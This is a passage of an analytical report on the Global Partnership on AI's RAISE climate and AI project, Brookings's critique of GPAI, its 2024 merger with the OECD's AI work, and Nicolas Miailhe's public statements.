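Several people involved in the guides had links to the suppliers listed in them. DeepMind, Witherspoon's employer, is on the electricity list, and both editions cite its work for Google's wind farms as a success. Open Climate Fix, which forecasts solar power, is also listed as a supplier and cited as a success, and Jack Kelly, who works there, sat on the guides' steering committee. Himanshu Gupta of Climate AI reviewed the 2024 guide, which lists Climate AI under agriculture. The guides state that inclusion is not an endorsement, but they don't point out these links.

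### What the work changed

RAISE acted on some of its own recommendations through the footprint report and the net-zero guides, and it worked with the United Kingdom to explore a shared data space for net-zero projects. Its influence on other governments is much harder to find. In its archive, GPAI credits its social media project with influencing the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. It makes no such claim for RAISE, saying only that the project had "taken steps" to have its recommendations implemented. Governments can use advice without naming the source, but GPAI had good reason to publicize any influence RAISE had.

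Other signs of uptake are limited to praise or mentions. Two UN climate envoys praised the 2021 report in the press release for its launch. In 2022 GPAI wrote that several member countries were very interested in supporting RAISE's next steps, but it didn't name them. CEIMIA, the Montréal centre that supported RAISE, continued to use the work it had helped to produce. CEIMIA's *Artificial Intelligence for the Environment* describes the centre's later environmental projects as building on the 2021 report, and one of its employees drew on the biodiversity report for a blog post, Glory, in *Flora, Fauna and Data*.

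Even a policy that matched a recommendation would prove little about the report's influence unless it cited the report. For example, Britain already required major government suppliers to commit to net zero when the 2021 report recommended such a rule. Clutton-Brock and colleagues cited the British rule as a precedent, so the government influenced the report.

The project's closest link to standards is Miailhe's contribution to a French roadmap. In October 2024 the French environment ministry, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners, brought together experts from the main international standards bodies to coordinate their work on AI's environmental impact. The resulting roadmap came out for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The ministry's updated edition, *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), lists Miailhe as a contributor to the first version only, under GPAI's name.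 The roadmap covers much of the same ground as the footprint report, including the split between direct and indirect effects, but it doesn't cite any RAISE report. It is therefore evidence that he took part in work on standards, but not that a standard adopted RAISE's ideas.

The measurement gaps from 2022 have narrowed but remain open. In February 2025 Golestan Sally Radwan, the UN Environment Programme's chief digital officer, told UNRIC (2025), a UN information service, that there were still no agreed standards for what to measure or how. *Measuring what matters* (2025), a review by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, found that methods for different stages of AI's life cycle were inconsistent and that estimates of energy use were often indirect. Standards have since made the most progress. The ITU was still writing one for AI systems when it published *AI Standards for Global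 Impact*, but by February 2026 a roadmap from the French Ministry of Environment listed the ITU's guidelines as published. Major European and IEEE standards were still in preparation. The roadmap also reports that shared data is still lacking and that AI's share is hard to isolate in data centres that also do other work. It suggests that assessments could begin with greenhouse gases alone and add water and materials later, and it accepts a description in words where indirect effects can't be calculated. The ITU (2026) still saw "crucial gaps" in how AI's energy use, water use, emissions and electronic waste are measured and managed.

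## GPAI's effectiveness, the OECD merger and Miailhe's views

GPAI had already merged with the OECD's AI work when the last RAISE guide came out in September 2024. Its membership had nearly doubled in four years, but its other achievements were in dispute. The main critique is *A new institution for governing AI?*, a commentary that the American think tank Brookings published on 20 September 2024. It traced GPAI's troubles to a poor structure, an unstable budget and an unclear mission.

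Brookings gave no figures for GPAI's budget or staff turnover, named no failed projects, and dated the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early. But GPAI's own documents support much of Brookings's case.

### Structure and money

According to Brookings, Canada and France accepted the OECD as GPAI's host for convenience but would have preferred an independent institution that they led. Their Centres of Expertise in Montréal and Paris organised the working groups, so the two countries were in charge of all the substantive work. Other members felt little ownership of it, and outside organisations, even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute.

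The point about the OECD is overstated, since the OECD had observers in the working groups and consulted GPAI's experts on its 2022 footprint report. The point about ownership has better support. In their annual report for 2022, GPAI's experts gave four examples of projects with member governments, three with the United Kingdom and one with Singapore. Neither country hosted a Centre, so governments other than Canada and France could get involved if they wanted to. But these were only two of GPAI's 25 members at the time, and the experts had good reason to show cooperation at its best.

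The Centres also made GPAI hard to fund. Brookings pointed out that governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's institution, which funding a working group would have required. GPAI had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff turnover was high as a result, and the early momentum faded. Brookings estimated that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

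GPAI's secretariat probably had much less than that. In the concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024) put members' contributions to the secretariat at €54,000. If that was each member's annual share and all 29 paid it, the total was about €1.6 million. The Centres had additional budgets, but these depended on the continued interest of Canada, France and Japan, which by then had a Centre in Tokyo.

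### An unclear mission

Brookings considered GPAI's mission its most fundamental problem. The founders originally planned an international panel on AI like the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change. The United States joined only in 2020, partly to shape the new body and to build a coalition to isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC, so the founders dropped the word "panel" from the name.

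Many experts still joined believing they would help make international policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that policymaking was a job for governments, which already met at places like the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. In Brookings' view, the confusion frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs".

The 2022 annual report contains both ideas of the mission. Shields wrote in her foreword that GPAI's role was to "set the standards" for using AI. But the experts quoted President Macron, who had told them at the 2021 summit that it would be up to governments to decide on collective rules. Elsewhere they described GPAI as assessing information about AI "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", which is the wording of the IPCC's mandate. In practice, GPAI's working groups ran separate projects, and for 2023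 they planned to continue nine and start eight more. RAISE combined policy advice for governments with practical guides for companies.

### What the experts counted as impact

The experts' own account of their results was much more favourable. For the annual report, GPAI defined a project's impact as what it had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the Sustainable Development Goals. In practice, GPAI listed the development goals that each project matched but did not measure progress towards them. A published report could therefore count as impact even if nobody acted on it, although The Future Society had advised GPAI in 2020 to measure how such work affected society.

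Many of the achievements listed were early steps. The pandemic project had started working with five teams on disease modelling, and the project on privacy technology had picked two cases to demonstrate the following year. RAISE reported that it had "anchored" its 2021 climate report in institutions such as the UN Environment Programme and Brookings, but didn't explain what this meant. Two years later, Brookings criticised GPAI's output.

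Other results were more concrete:

- The data justice project tested its guidance with 12 local partners in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania.
- The data trusts project studied how trusts could serve cyclists in London, small farmers in India and climate migrants in Peru.
- The social media project successfully pushed for pilot studies in two international forums against extremist content, by its own account.
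- RAISE obtained "significant funding" from the United Kingdom for a catalogue of net-zero data.

These examples make "a dearth of useful outputs" look too harsh, although all of them come from the people who did the work.

The experts don't seem to have been satisfied either. In 2022, they appealed to governments to adopt projects, which meant joining a project's steering group or helping to expand it. They probably wouldn't have put this request first if most governments had already been using their work. They also proposed prize contests for responsible AI, which would cost between 250,000 (in an unstated currency) and several million.

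### From a hosting dispute to a merger

Brookings presented the merger as a correction of GPAI's flaws. The concept note gives a more immediate cause. The OECD's agreement with Canada and France to host GPAI's secretariat ran only until December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a new agreement that year but failed, for reasons GPAI did not explain. They extended the old one to 30 June 2024, and a working group of 18 interested members looked for a permanent solution.

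The group met five times between January and May and came up with two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. On 7 March the Executive Council of government officials chose the joint body. It approved a detailed proposal on 4 June, on condition that the text clarified the role of the Centres. One member then asked for clearer language on equal treatment and control of the budget.

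The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June and sent it to ministers, who had until 28 June to comment. Silence counted as approval. The OECD (2024) announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3–4 July.

The deadline explains the rush, but Brookings may still be right about the underlying reasons. If governments had been happy with GPAI as it was, they could have kept its structure and found another host.

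The main changes were these:

| | GPAI before the merger | Integrated partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 29 | 44 countries at launch |
| Main decisions | Council of member governments | Plenary of member governments, by consensus; ministers meet in a Council |
| Preparation of the work | Steering Committee of five governments and six non-government members | Steering Group of governments, stakeholder groups, Centres and working group co-chairs, with no power to decide |
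| Secretariat | Separate, with the OECD as host | Part of the OECD, under OECD rules of procedure |
| Contribution | €54,000 | €20,000 for countries outside the OECD; OECD members pay through its core budget |
| Reports | Experts' opinions, with a disclaimer | GPAI and OECD logos only with the Plenary's approval |

Six of the 44 countries did not belong to the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The concept note promises them an "equal footing" in every decision, and their citizens were to be eligible for jobs in the secretariat. Their equality is limited, however, because the budget the partnership approves is also part of the OECD's overall budget, which the OECD's members adopt. The six countries' fees came to only €120,000 a year in total, so OECD members pay almost all of the cost.

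The merger gave the secretariat a stable source of income, but the Centres still depend on their own governments for money. The Centres' practical projects therefore still face the obstacle Brookings described, that one government has to pay another's institution.

### What the experts gained and lost

The merger combined GPAI's experts with ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI specialists. GPAI brought four working groups, and the OECD brought six on topics such as AI incidents and computing. Under the concept note, governments nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others to improve the balance. Experts can stay indefinitely, whereas GPAI had fixed terms. The note does not mention self-nomination, which GPAI had allowed since 2022.

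The experts got some of the closer contact with governments they had asked for. The co-chairs of their groups attend the Plenary as observers and can propose projects in the Steering Group. Their work can also have more authority than before, because governments back the reports that the Plenary approves.

Since the merger, however, the experts have had less control over the text of official reports. The secretariat drafts an outline with the experts and takes it to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comments. It then writes the full report in consultation with the experts and submits it to the Plenary for approval. Because the Plenary decides by consensus, a single government can hold up a report. Before the merger, governments also made the final decisions on GPAI's work plans, but the experts' reports did not need their approval.

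Experts who want more freedom can work outside the official programme. They inform the members through the secretariat, and the members have three weeks to comment. The results then appear under a separate, related brand, and the partnership doesn't pay for them. GPAI did not specify what happens if a member objects.

RAISE's last guide dates from September 2024, during the transition between the two systems. The new Plenary planned to hold its first official meeting that autumn, and it met in Paris on 12–13 November, according to DeMello's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*. Governments therefore probably did not approve the guide, which is best read, like GPAI's earlier reports, as its authors' opinion.

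Experts can also publish under their own names on the OECD's AI blog. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* there on 4 December 2026, with a notice that the views were theirs alone. They argued that governments should make society more resilient to AI's failures without waiting for reliable estimates of the risks. Miailhe, who had led RAISE with Tiedrich, was not an author.

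The Centres no longer control the working groups, which the OECD's secretariat now coordinates. In return, each Centre has a seat on the Steering Group and can lead practical projects. Every member country can also name national AI institutes to take part, so Canada and France are less privileged than before. These changes address Brookings' complaint about the structure more fully than the new budget addresses its complaint about money.

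### GPAI in 2026

GPAI still had 44 member countries at the Belgrade summit in December 2024, the first after the merger, according to the OECD (2024). By 2026, Malta and Saudi Arabia had joined, bringing membership to 46 countries and the European Union. The OECD counts more than 500 people in the expert community. GPAI's Council met in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside the India AI Impact Summit.

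GPAI has survived, but these numbers are weak evidence that it has become more effective. Its expert community grew at least partly because the merger combined two networks. Brookings predicted that the merger would fix GPAI's problems, but it made that prediction only two months after the announcement, too early for any results.

### What Miailhe has said

There is no known statement by Miailhe that assesses GPAI's effectiveness or the OECD merger. He may have made one, but his known statements on related subjects don't assess either.

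Miailhe's most relevant publication predates GPAI. In *AI & Global Governance*, on 20 December 2018, Miailhe (2018) supported the Canadian and French plan for an AI panel like the IPCC. He argued that AI resembled climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, and that a panel could establish facts against which to measure progress. He wanted it to avoid the IPCC's weaknesses by being more precise about how certain its findings were, paying more attention to political and cultural differences, and involving civil society more. He thought it would also need to be stricter about sources that had not been peer-reviewed, because writing on AI included so much scaremongering.

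These are his own words, but they are about a scientific panel, and GPAI became something different. He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he regretted the change.

Miailhe came closest to criticizing GPAI publicly in the experts' 2022 appeal to governments, but that was a collective text. He was one of 17 people on the report's advisory body, and the report doesn't show who wrote or supported which part.

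In *Interview with Nicolas Miailhe* (Mac Donald, 2023), published on 4 July 2023, Miailhe said that bureaucracies "usually don't innovate well". He thought start-ups, non-profit organisations and companies were better at developing new ways to govern AI, such as certification schemes. But he didn't trust companies to serve the public interest on their own, and wanted philanthropists to help fill the gap. He didn't mention GPAI, which he was working for at the time and which appears only in the biography above the interview. His examples of slow regulation were data protection and cybersecurity.

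Miailhe came closer to the subject in *Responsible Adoption of General-Purpose AI*, a report from the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), which advises the intergovernmental forum APEC on policy. The report covers a seminar that he convened with Alex Parle of PECC's American committee in California on 18–19 September 2024, two months after the merger. In their summary, they call for a network of national AI safety institutes and for the "modernization and optimization" of international organisations, but their examples are APEC and PECC, not GPAI.

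Two of the report's 21 policy ideas mention GPAI. One is to work with the UN, UNESCO and "OECD/GPAI" on a scientific consensus about where AI is heading, including periodic reports on the state of the science. The other is to discuss training and common standards with the merged body and others, while the UN coordinates. Both ideas include GPAI as a useful partner but don't assess its record. The convenors drafted the ideas and revised them after the discussions, so the ideas are closer to Miailhe's own views than the 2022 report is, though he shares responsibility for them with Parle.

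His current roles do not show what he thinks of the merger either. In 2023 he already belonged to both of the networks it joined, ONE AI and GPAI. His OECD profile now lists him as a civil society representative in the expert groups on AI risk and accountability, AI incidents and AI compute. He also co-founded AI Safety Connect, which brings governments, companies and other organisations together to coordinate on the safety of advanced AI. His company, PRISM Eval, also studies how AI models work internally.
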